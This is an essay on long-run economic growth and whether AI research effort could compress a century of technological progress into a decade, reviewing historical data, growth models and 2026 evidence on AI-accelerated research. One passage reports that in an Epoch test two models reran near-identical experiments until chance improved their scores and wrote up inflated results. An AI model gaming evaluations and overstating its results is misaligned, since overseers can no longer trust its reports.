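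Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones got their figures. Where they had a census, they worked backwards from it. Historians can do this well if they know how many people were born, died and migrated, but nobody knows this for most countries before 1800, so McEvedy and Jones seem to have picked round numbers. They have England gaining 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700. For 35 percent of countries, they assigned the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They wrote that there was really nothing on which to base a calculation for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they supplied numbers anyway.

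McEvedy and Jones also guessed how many people a given kind of economy could support. Their population figures therefore depend on their opinions about the economy, which makes them a poor independent measure of economic growth. They chose their world total for the year 1 partly because it fit an "exponentially rising curve", so a researcher who fits a growth curve to their numbers is to some extent recovering the curve they already had in mind. The similarity between their world totals and earlier ones isn't independent support either, because they adjusted theirs to agree.

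By Guinnane's count, Maddison revised 40 percent of the atlas's population figures for 1500 but only 23 percent of those for the year 1000. Some revisions were large, such as doubling the estimate of Peru's population in the year 1000. In DeLong's method, a mistake about population changes both the number of people and the income inferred from their growth.

The income figures also have problems. DeLong's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* (2016) quotes Emanuele Felice's objection that the Maddison estimates treat cost-of-living differences between countries as constant over centuries, or even millennia.

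*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) examined Michael Kremer's 1993 proposal that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological data gave no clear support for steady acceleration, and Garfinkel concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

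In the discussion under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that population figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. On Kremer's figures, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth sped up from 0.037 percent a year in the first period to 0.061 percent in the second. But if 255 million people were alive in the year 1, one and a half times Kremer's figure, growth slowed from 0.042 percent a year to 0.034 percent.

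### What the criticism leaves standing

Even very poor data can give a usable estimate of average growth over a very long period, because the calculation divides the logarithm of the error by thousands of years. Kremer's figures give average population growth of 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1500. If the starting population was ten times larger than he estimated, the average falls to 0.02 percent, and if it was ten times smaller, the average rises to 0.06 percent. If humanity had started from a single couple in 10,000 BCE, it would have needed to grow by only 0.17 percent a year to reach 425 million by 1500.

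So growth before 1500 was certainly far slower than growth since 1900, and Garfinkel agrees that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. The claims that growth passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE and 0.3 percent around 1400 are weaker, because they require accurate rates for much shorter periods, which can't be obtained from the sources.

### Pritchett's backward check

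One can also bound past growth without any historical data. People can't survive below some minimum income, so if income today is a known multiple of that minimum, it can't have been growing quickly forever. Pritchett (1997) states in the abstract of *Divergence, Big Time* that a lower bound on past income gives an upper bound on growth.

Pritchett set the minimum income at $250 a year in 1985 prices, after adjusting for the lower cost of living in poor countries. No country has had a lower income for long. People with that income would be expected to eat about 1,600 calories a day, a level that countries have recorded almost only during famines and other disasters. Their predicted child mortality is 765 deaths per 1,000, and demographers think a population needs a rate below 600 to remain stable.

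In Chad, for example, income per person was $399 in 1990. American income per person had risen 8.75-fold since 1870. If Chad's had risen as much, people there would have lived on $46 a year in 1870. That is impossible, so Chad must have grown more slowly. If its income per person was at least $250 in 1870, its growth can't have averaged more than 0.39 percent a year.

Benjamin Jones applied the same reasoning to frontier countries. American income is now roughly 100 times subsistence. Growing that much at 2 percent a year takes 233 years, so growth at that rate can't have continued without a break since before the 1790s. If the true multiple is 50 or 200, that date moves by only 35 years.

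Pritchett's figures give a similar date. American income in 1870 was $2,063, about eight times the minimum. A rise of that size takes 107 years at 2 percent growth, so growth at that rate could not have started before the 1760s.

This is the firmest result in the subject, and it would hold even if the atlas's figures were made up. But it applies only to income per person, and total output could have grown faster while population was rising. The check also can't show whether growth jumped suddenly or accelerated slowly, or rule out earlier periods of growth whose gains people later lost.

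### Steady growth since 1870

One way to forecast growth is to use only the part of the historical record with good data. American income per person has followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic graph since 1870. Pritchett fitted such a line to the years up to 1929 and extended it to 1994, where its forecast was off by only 10 percent.

Growth in other rich countries has been less regular. The 17 countries in Pritchett's sample grew by an average of 1.5 percent a year from 1870 to 1960, 3.2 percent from 1960 to 1980 and 1.5 percent from 1980 to 1994. The sample is also selective, because it leaves out countries such as Argentina that were once comparatively rich and then fell behind.

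If the past trend continues, frontier income will grow about 2 percent a year until 2100, and world output will grow slightly faster because of population growth and catch-up. Experts in a survey that Davidson cites gave a similar forecast, averaging 2.1 percent a year for world income per person, and all of them were at least 90 percent confident that growth would average less than 5 percent. But they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. The survey showed them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but none from earlier, and it didn't ask about outcomes they considered unlikely.

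### A curve that reaches infinity in 2047

Roodman used the whole record since 10,000 BCE and let the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0, and a larger economy grows faster if B is above 0. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 1.46 and takes 68 percent as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 63 years, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

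In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Its annual growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since roughly halved.

To account for events such as wars, plagues and lucky inventions, Roodman added random shocks to the formula and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Output became infinite before 3000 BCE in some simulations and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* puts the model's probability of annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2043 at 50 percent. Roodman's new version of the work, *On the probability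 distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), again arrived at 2047.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. An infinity in a model usually means the model leaves out something that has become important, such as the time it takes to adopt an invention. When Roodman added natural resources to a related model, the simulated economy grew explosively, used them up and collapsed.

A date as precise as 2047 also suggests more certainty than the data allow. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* applied a similar rule to parts of DeLong's series. Extrapolating from growth between about 0 and 500 CE reached infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, extrapolating from growth between 500 and 1000 reached it around 2100, and extrapolating from growth between 1300 and 1950 reached it in the late twentieth century.

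### A series of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he took DeLong's series, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and fitted a combination of three exponential curves to two million years of output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Equivalent annual growth | Speed-up over previous mode |
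|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | about 140 times |

The industrial rate of 11.6 percent is far above anything the world economy has achieved, because Hanson's fitted curve makes the change from farming to industry very gradual. In the curve, industry becomes the larger contributor only in 2020, and growth approaches 11.6 percent long after that.

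If another mode arrived and sped growth up by as much as earlier ones did, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. The timing depends on what stays the same between modes. If each mode lasts until it has raised world output by as much as its predecessors did, the next should have started by 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

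With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, one year would bring as much growth as about 530 years at 3 percent. Annual growth of 30 percent would hardly count as a new mode, since it is only 2.4 times Hanson's industrial rate when both are measured in logarithms. So if Hanson's pattern is a precedent for anything, it is for growth much faster than 30 percent a year.

The obvious weakness of Hanson's forecast is that it rests on only two transitions between economic modes, plus a looser comparison with the growth of animal brains. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts the forecast as a reasonable best guess but finds no strong reason to expect modes to follow a regular pattern.

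Roodman objects that the model, which adds exponential curves together, has no theory behind it. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every economic revolution existed two million years ago and took a long time to become noticeable. Christiano adds that three exponentials need more adjustable parameters than one accelerating curve and still fit the period since 1500 badly. That period has the best data, and the growth rate rose over several centuries of it.

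However, Roodman's own tests favour some kind of break. When Roodman fitted the power law only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. In the same test for 1870 and 1913, output was higher than in over 90 percent of the simulations, so growth in the nineteenth century was unusually fast even for an accelerating curve.

Kremer offered evidence for gradual acceleration that doesn't depend on world totals. In five regions that had long been cut off from one another, the ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched the ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. A perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 120, but Davidson notes that Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate. We can't tell from the data whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, and it may have done both.

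### How the forecasts compare with growth since the 1960s

Recent decades are a much better test than ancient ones because economists actually measured output. On Roodman's curve, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity. With B at 0.55 and infinity in 2047, growth should now be about 9 percent a year. In Hanson's model, growth in 2020 should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, or 5.7 percent, and still rising. For the steady reading, one can estimate growth by adding population growth to 2 percent growth in income per person.

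| | Growth of world output in 1968 | Growth of world output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent income growth plus population growth | 4% | 3% |
| Power law ending in 2047 | 2% | 9% |
| Hanson's growth modes | 4% | 6% |
| Actual | about 5% (average for 1950–75) | 3.1% (IMF forecast) |

The simplest reading does best by a wide margin. The other two predicted that growth would speed up after the 1960s, but it slowed down. The comparison isn't perfect, since DeLong's series includes the allowance for new goods and the IMF's doesn't, but adding 0.7 points to the last figure wouldn't change the ranking. In Roodman's own test, all four observations since 1990 were lower than his model predicted.

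Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes doubling times that shrank along a nearly straight line, which would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, until the pattern ended in 1960. Davidson's explanation is that from about 1880 richer people began having fewer children, so more output no longer brought more people to think of ideas. If that is right, slow growth since then isn't evidence against the power law as a description of earlier centuries. But his explanation would also remove the basis for Roodman's date of 2047, because Roodman's curve assumes that the process continued without a break. If AI restored the feedback between output and ideas, growth might accelerate again, starting whenever the AI arrived.

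### Growth rose tenfold, or by three points

Davidson argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, has some precedent. Benjamin Jones agreed that growth had accelerated a great deal but thought this was a poor reason to consider 30 percent plausible. The ratio between the two historical rates depends heavily on the earlier one, which nobody knows well, while the rise in percentage points barely depends on it.

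| Earlier growth rate | Ratio of 3% to it | Next rate if the ratio repeats | Rise in percentage points | Next rate if the rise repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 2.7 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 2.9 | 5.9% |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 2.97 | 6.0% |
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 3 | 6% |

Jones asked whether someone who believed ancient growth was 0.03 percent should conclude that 300 percent growth is possible. The question is hard to answer because, as Guinnane and Garfinkel found, the population figures are poor. The growth rate chosen as possible also makes a large difference to conversions. A decade of 6 percent growth contains 20 years of growth at the 3 percent baseline, compared with 89 for a decade of 30 percent growth.

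Davidson conceded that the ratio is sensitive and gave the argument less weight, but defended it with a story about two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and says that another tenfold rise can't be ruled out. The other replies that growth has only ever risen by about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3 percent would be crazy, since the economy would double in 25 years and centuries of progress would happen in a decade. The first economist turned out to be right. A decade at 3 percent contains 99 years of growth at 0.3 percent by the equivalent-years formula, so a forecast of modern growth would have sounded almost exactly like today's claim about 30 percent to someone in 1600.

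The story shows that growth can rise by more percentage points than it did before. Repeating the earlier rise would have taken growth from 0.3 percent to only about 0.6 percent, but it reached 3 percent. However, Davidson chose 1600 knowing what came next. An economist in 1910 could have used the same argument to predict another tenfold rise, which still hasn't happened more than a century later. On Davidson's dates, growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and about 500 years to rise from there to 3 percent. If the next interval had shrunk in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s.

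Davidson's other defence was to count only growth rates that lasted for several consecutive doublings of world output. This excludes a rate of zero, which would make the ratio infinite. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't give a ratio of ten. In the textbook series, output doubled less than twice between 1500 and 1800, so growth of 0.3 or 0.4 percent may have been only a stage on the way to modern growth. The most recent slower rate that clearly meets the rule is the average from 5000 BCE to 1500, about 0.07 percent, which lasted for nearly seven doublings. Modern growth is about 40 times as fast, and another 40-fold rise would mean 120 percent a year. If the output estimate for 5000 BCE is wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio could be anywhere from about 28 to 80.

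Davidson used the tenfold rise to answer people who dismiss 30 percent growth because it sounds absurd, not to show that such growth is likely. This answer works whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, because someone who accepts past jumps still has to explain why there will be no more. But the tenfold rise doesn't support 30 percent growth any more than it supports 6 or 120 percent. Choosing among those rates requires knowing what would cause the acceleration and how strong the cause would be.

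## Work out how much research effort a speed-up needs

The standard explanation in growth theory for why growth sped up before 1900 is that better technology let the same land feed more people, and more people had more ideas. Doubling a country's workers, tools and land doubles its output even without new technology. But the extra people also find extra ideas, which everybody can use at the same time, so output more than doubles and can support still more people.

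*Explosive growth from AI automation* uses an American estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent. Doubling every input would therefore multiply output by about 2.5. Land can't double, but growth still accelerates if doubling workers and machines on the same land raises output by at least 60 percent.

Falling birth rates later broke this feedback, but research effort kept growing, partly because a larger share of people went into research. That share can't rise forever, so the number of human researchers must eventually grow no faster than the population, whose growth is about 1 percent a year and slowing. AI could restore the feedback, because an economy whose AI systems do research can spend its output on chips to run more AI researchers, whatever happens to birth rates.

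### A model of research

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a simple model to estimate how much research effort a century in a decade would take:

growth rate of technology = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, measured in equivalent human researchers. A is the level of technology, measured as total factor productivity (TFP), and a is a constant.

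The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. When more people do research at the same time, more of them make the same discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 68 percent faster, and multiplying it by 100 makes progress about 32 times faster.

The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find, presumably because researchers find the easy ones first. If β is 2.4, the value they use, the same researchers would produce less than a fifth of today's growth rate once technology had doubled.

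Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Since the number of researchers has risen enormously and growth hasn't, their productivity must have fallen. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a passage that Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*.

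Comparing the fall in research productivity with the rise in technology gives an estimate of β. If researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), the data for 1930 to 2015 give a β of 3.1. If they sometimes do, duplication explains part of the fall and β must be lower. The two effects are hard to separate in the data because the number of researchers and the level of technology rose together, so Bloom and colleagues assumed a λ of 0.75, which gives a β of 2.4.

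The paper's baseline of 1.25 percent a year follows from these values. Research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round to 4. When S grows by 4 percent a year, S^0.75 grows by 3 percent. Progress is steady if ideas get harder to find at the same rate, so A^2.4 must also grow by 3 percent, and A by 3 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent.

So the baseline is a prediction from the growth in researchers, although it falls within the range of measured TFP growth rates. Under this baseline, an ordinary century of progress requires about 50 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. If research effort stayed at today's level, the model would give only 46 years' worth of progress in the next hundred.

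### The effort needed for a century in a decade

To find how much technology improves over a period, one can rearrange the model and add up the contributions of each moment. With today's technology set at 1 and today's effort called S₀, the result after T years is

A(T)^β = 1 + β × 0.0125 × ∫(S/S₀)^λ dt

The integral is the area under a graph of (S/S₀)^λ from now until year T. If effort stays constant for a decade, the area is 10.

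A century of continuous growth at 1.25 percent multiplies technology by 3.49, and 3.49^2.4 is about 20.1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by β × 0.0125, which is 0.03, gives a required area of about 636. Fitting a century of progress into a decade therefore takes an area about 64 times what constant effort would give over that decade.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the required rise in effort as "a factor of 600 or more". The calculation assumes that effort jumps on the first day. Making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times the effort. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the usual rate, to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over the decade, this growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the jump makes the average growth rate too low, and report that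 an exact calculation gives growth of around 100 percent a year.

| Path of research effort | Effort after ten years (today = 1) | Equivalent years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps 21.5-fold, then grows 40% a year | 620 | 89 |
| Jumps 21.5-fold, then grows at a continuous 40% a year | 1,180 | 100 |
| Doubles at once, then grows 103% a year | 2,400 | 100 |
| Grows 121% a year from today's level | 2,700 | 100 |

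The first path falls short of a century because the model's rates are continuous and the 40 percent compounds only once a year.

The third path starts when AI reaches parity, meaning it contributes as much research as all human researchers combined and so doubles the total. Research effort then has to rise another 1,200-fold, or 2,700-fold without that initial doubling. These increases are far larger than the 50-fold increase in an ordinary century because the researchers have a tenth of the time, and people working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work than the same number working one after another.

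The research effort needed depends heavily on λ, the less certain of the two exponents. Long-run growth depends only on the ratio of λ to β, which is about the same for both of Bloom's pairs of values. But duplication of research matters much more over ten years. With the ratio held at 0.3125, fitting a century of progress into a decade takes a 900-fold rise from today's effort if λ is 1 and a 27,000-fold rise if λ is 0.5.

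λ could be higher or lower for AI than for human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu's finding that about half of the apparent duplication is really a fall in average ability, because the most talented people go into research first. Copies of an AI don't get less able as their number grows, which suggests a λ closer to 1. But researchers who rely on similar AI tools may converge on the same ideas. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence from Hao and colleagues that scientists who adopt AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by 4.63 percent. This evidence is about people using AI, and millions of copies of one model might well duplicate even more work.

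### How much effort AI might supply

The argument for a century of progress in a decade is that AI research effort would grow much faster than even these figures require. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms were making training three times as efficient each year. Together these raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. They argue that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about as fast. With 2.5 times as much hardware to run models each year, companies could run 25 times as many copies each year.

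Research effort has to grow from today's level by a factor of only 2.2 a year to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. So the trends could slow down a great deal and still be fast enough, provided that AI reaches parity and the extra copies add to research.

In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing altogether at parity, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (A later passage gives ten billion-fold for what appears to be the same case, which doesn't match the table of scenarios.)

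If research effort grows fivefold a year from today's level, the formula implies that technology will be 33 times as advanced after ten years, equal to about 280 years of progress at the baseline rate. If total effort first doubles and then grows fivefold a year, technology becomes 41 times as advanced, equal to about 300 years of progress. The paper's figures are 50-fold and more than 300 years. The 33-fold result fits the paper's scenario better, because only the AI half of the effort grows fivefold, while the number of human researchers rises by 4 percent a year. Both results comfortably support the paper's conclusion.

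Most of the progress comes late. The first five years bring 81 years' worth of progress, and the first century's worth takes about five and a half years.

In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year and the model gives about 660 years of progress in a decade. Unlike the conservative scenario, this requires AI to speed up the improvement of its own software. Ordinary research tools don't create lasting feedback of this kind. The first successful plain-paper photocopier, introduced in 1959, presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next one, but the effect soon faded. For AI software to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even.

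### Experiments and equipment

So far the model treats research as pure thought. Chemists also need laboratories, and a drug trial needs patients. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this in a footnote by splitting research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for about 70 percent of research spending. If P stays constant, C has to rise 82,000-fold for steady growth to produce a century of progress in a decade, because 82,000^0.7 is about 2,700. The paper allows for a 10,000-fold rise, which is about right for the path with the immediate jump but too low for steady growth. Even 82,000 is less than a hundredth of the ten million-fold rise in the conservative scenario, which would still produce about 170 years of progress.

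MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to get more out of each experiment. If experiments were scarce, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and designing the best ones, and it could reanalyse old data or use simulations. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. Fast progress in fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics, could also make up for slow progress in others, though they note that Baumol's effect can shrink a field's contribution to TFP as the field advances.

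The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, although at a worsening rate. This assumption matters more than the 0.7. If the elasticity were 0.5 and physical inputs stayed constant, even infinite cognitive labour could raise total research effort only 3.3-fold, and the decade would bring at most 18 years of progress. With an elasticity of 2/3, the value Davidson used for the whole economy, the limit would be 35 years. At either value, AI would have to expand the laboratories as well as the thinking to achieve a century of progress in a decade. Robots might expand the laboratories, but that would take time.

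A second footnote tests a different kind of limit, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. Researchers might do the work that can be divided up first and then have to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. To represent this, the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of research effort:

growth rate of technology = θ × ln S

Here θ is a constant, and the units of S are chosen so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as with a λ of 0.75. Starting from TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year, a ten million-fold rise in effort then gives growth of 19.6 percent a year. That is 13 times the starting rate, so a century of progress in a decade still seems possible.

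But 19.6 percent is the rate at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the growth rate rises in a straight line and averages about 10.6 percent, so the decade contains only 70 years of progress. Including the effect of ideas getting harder to find, with a β of 2.4, reduces this to about 38 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up no longer seems clear under these assumptions.

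| How research responds to effort | Years of progress in a decade |
|---|---|
| Cognitive effort is enough by itself | 280 |
| Physical inputs fixed, elasticity 1 | 170 |
| Logarithmic, ideas don't get harder to find | 70 |
| Logarithmic, ideas get harder to find | 38 |
| Physical inputs fixed, elasticity 2/3 | at most 35 |
| Physical inputs fixed, elasticity 0.5 | at most 18 |

*AI research effort grows fivefold a year from today's total effort.*

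Faster growth in research effort raises the figures in the lower rows only a little. If effort grew 25-fold a year, the logarithmic version with ideas getting harder to find would give about 54 years of progress instead of 38. How research works is therefore a better reason to doubt a century of progress in a decade than the supply of AI effort, which is the strongest part of the case.

### How much research AI does now

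The growth rates in the model apply once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. Starting from a small contribution wouldn't delay that point by much. If AI now contributed 1 percent as much as human researchers and its contribution grew fivefold a year, it would match theirs in under three years. Work that AI can't do at all would be a more serious obstacle, because extra copies wouldn't help with it.

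The paper's estimates of computing and efficiency are from March 2025, and its web version adds that bigger training runs may be yielding less than before. Newer evidence comes mostly from how AI companies use their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'.

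If a day of agent work were worth a day of human work, total effort would be 4.1 times human effort alone, and with a λ of 0.75, progress would be 2.9 times as fast. OpenAI doesn't expect its overall pace to rise as much as figures like these. People still set its research priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

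The company's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows how much AI agents' success depends on the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

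Completing assigned tasks is also easier than inventing a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of invention by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their work with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

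Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still didn't match the human method. This is one task based on one paper, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. But if a person has to check every result, AI adds much less research effort than its running time suggests.

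Epoch also tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

But AI can speed up research without working to that standard. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on an index of AI capabilities (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, one year brings nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate. METR tentatively estimates that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's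 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

If these estimates are right and a λ of 0.75 holds for AI research, AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's research effort, which would be parity within one company. However, the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and the speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

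In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. The two figures are close, and both are far below ten.

Even if every AI company did research ten times faster, that alone would not produce a century of technological progress in a decade. In the model, S is the research effort of the whole economy, including chemistry, farming and medicine, and AI companies account for a small part of it. Faster AI research matters for the conversion mainly because it may produce systems that can do research in other fields.

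OpenAI's success rates give a rough idea of how far those systems have to go. If researchers spent all their time on tasks like the ones in its November update, and AI did 46 percent of the work without taking any of their time, they would get 1.85 times as much done. At the 79 percent success rate for checking training runs, they would get nearly five times as much done. For a 2,700-fold increase, people could do no more than one part in 2,700 of the work. As long as some tasks need people, running more copies of today's models can't produce the fivefold yearly growth in research effort assumed in the paper.

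## Translate the speed-up into events and delays

"A century in a decade" gives little idea of what living through such a period would be like, so writers often turn the speed-up into a list of dated events. They choose a period of history, keep its starting date, and divide the time from the start to each later event by the speed-up:

new date = start + (old date − start) / speed-up

Astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969, about 44.5 years after the start of 1925. If everything from 1925 on had happened ten times as fast, they would have landed after about 4.5 years, in mid-1929.

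That example comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and 30 former colonies become independent within a year. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows around 200 days later (240 is closer, since the real interval was about 2,400 days). The number of transistors on a chip grows a millionfold in four years, doubling every ten weeks.

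If events moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Kennedy actually announced a blockade about six days after learning of the missiles, which would be about 15 hours at the faster pace.

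Davidson applies the same method to the spread of technologies. Britain and the United States electrified between 1880 and 1950, as factories gave up steam and water power and households got electricity. At ten times the speed, those 70 years become 7. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave 30 minutes of talk time after charging for ten hours. By 2021, 38 years later, about 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would take about 4 years at the faster pace.

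### Use the exact speed-up

With compounding, growth of 30 percent a year is 8.9 times as fast as growth of 3 percent, so each event takes slightly longer than in these examples.

| | Actual time | Ten times as fast | 8.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification | 70 years | 7 years | 7.9 years |
| Spread of mobile phones | 38 years | 3.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Start of 1925 to the moon landing | 44.5 years | 4.5 years | 5.0 years |
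| Discovery of fission to bomb test | 2,400 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours | 35 hours |

With the exact factor, the moon landing moves to the beginning of 1930, and the compressed decade ends with the technology of 2013.

World output actually grew by less than 3 percent a year during electrification. According to textbook figures, it grew by 1.8 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 2.6 percent a year from 1900 to 1950. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would therefore match the growth of 1880 to 1950 in about 6.3 years, so the rounded answer of 7 years is about as good as the more precise 7.9.

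Dates change much more if the speed-up builds gradually. Suppose the continuous growth rate rises in a straight line from 3 to 30 percent over the decade. The moon landing then happens in late 1933, and the decade ends with the technology of 1980, when there was not yet a commercial mobile phone.

### What the method assumes

Dividing every interval by ten assumes that people invent, build, adopt and make decisions ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect this. They point out that if every process sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order. They worry that technology would speed up while human thought, learning and negotiation mostly would not.

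They also illustrate the speed-up by imagining that the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happens on its usual dates, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have a tenth of their usual waking time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it.

Many institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this rule as a possible reason for the delay. If a process can't speed up, multiplying its length by the speed-up gives the amount of ordinary progress that happens while it runs.

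| Process | Length | Ordinary progress in that time, at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an FDA advisory meeting | 15 days | 5 months |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 4 months |
| A drug trial that follows patients for a year | 1 year | 10 years |
| A US presidential term | 4 years | 40 years |

The missile crisis appears in both tables because the two methods describe different dangers. In the first, leaders have 31 hours to avoid a nuclear war. In the second, they have the original 13 days, but a president has to deal with 40 years' worth of new weapons in one term.

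### Replaced capital, displaced workers and politics

Benjamin Jones argued that the cost of adjusting to new technology might prevent 30 percent growth. If productivity doubles every two and a half years, businesses almost certainly have to install new kinds of equipment. When aeroplanes replaced horses, people had to build airports and supply chains and learn new skills, while stables and coach drivers were no longer needed. Jones imagined hypersonic underground trains that cross the United States in a minute. Even if engineers could design them, somebody would have to dig the tunnels, and existing planes, airlines and pilots would lose most of their value.

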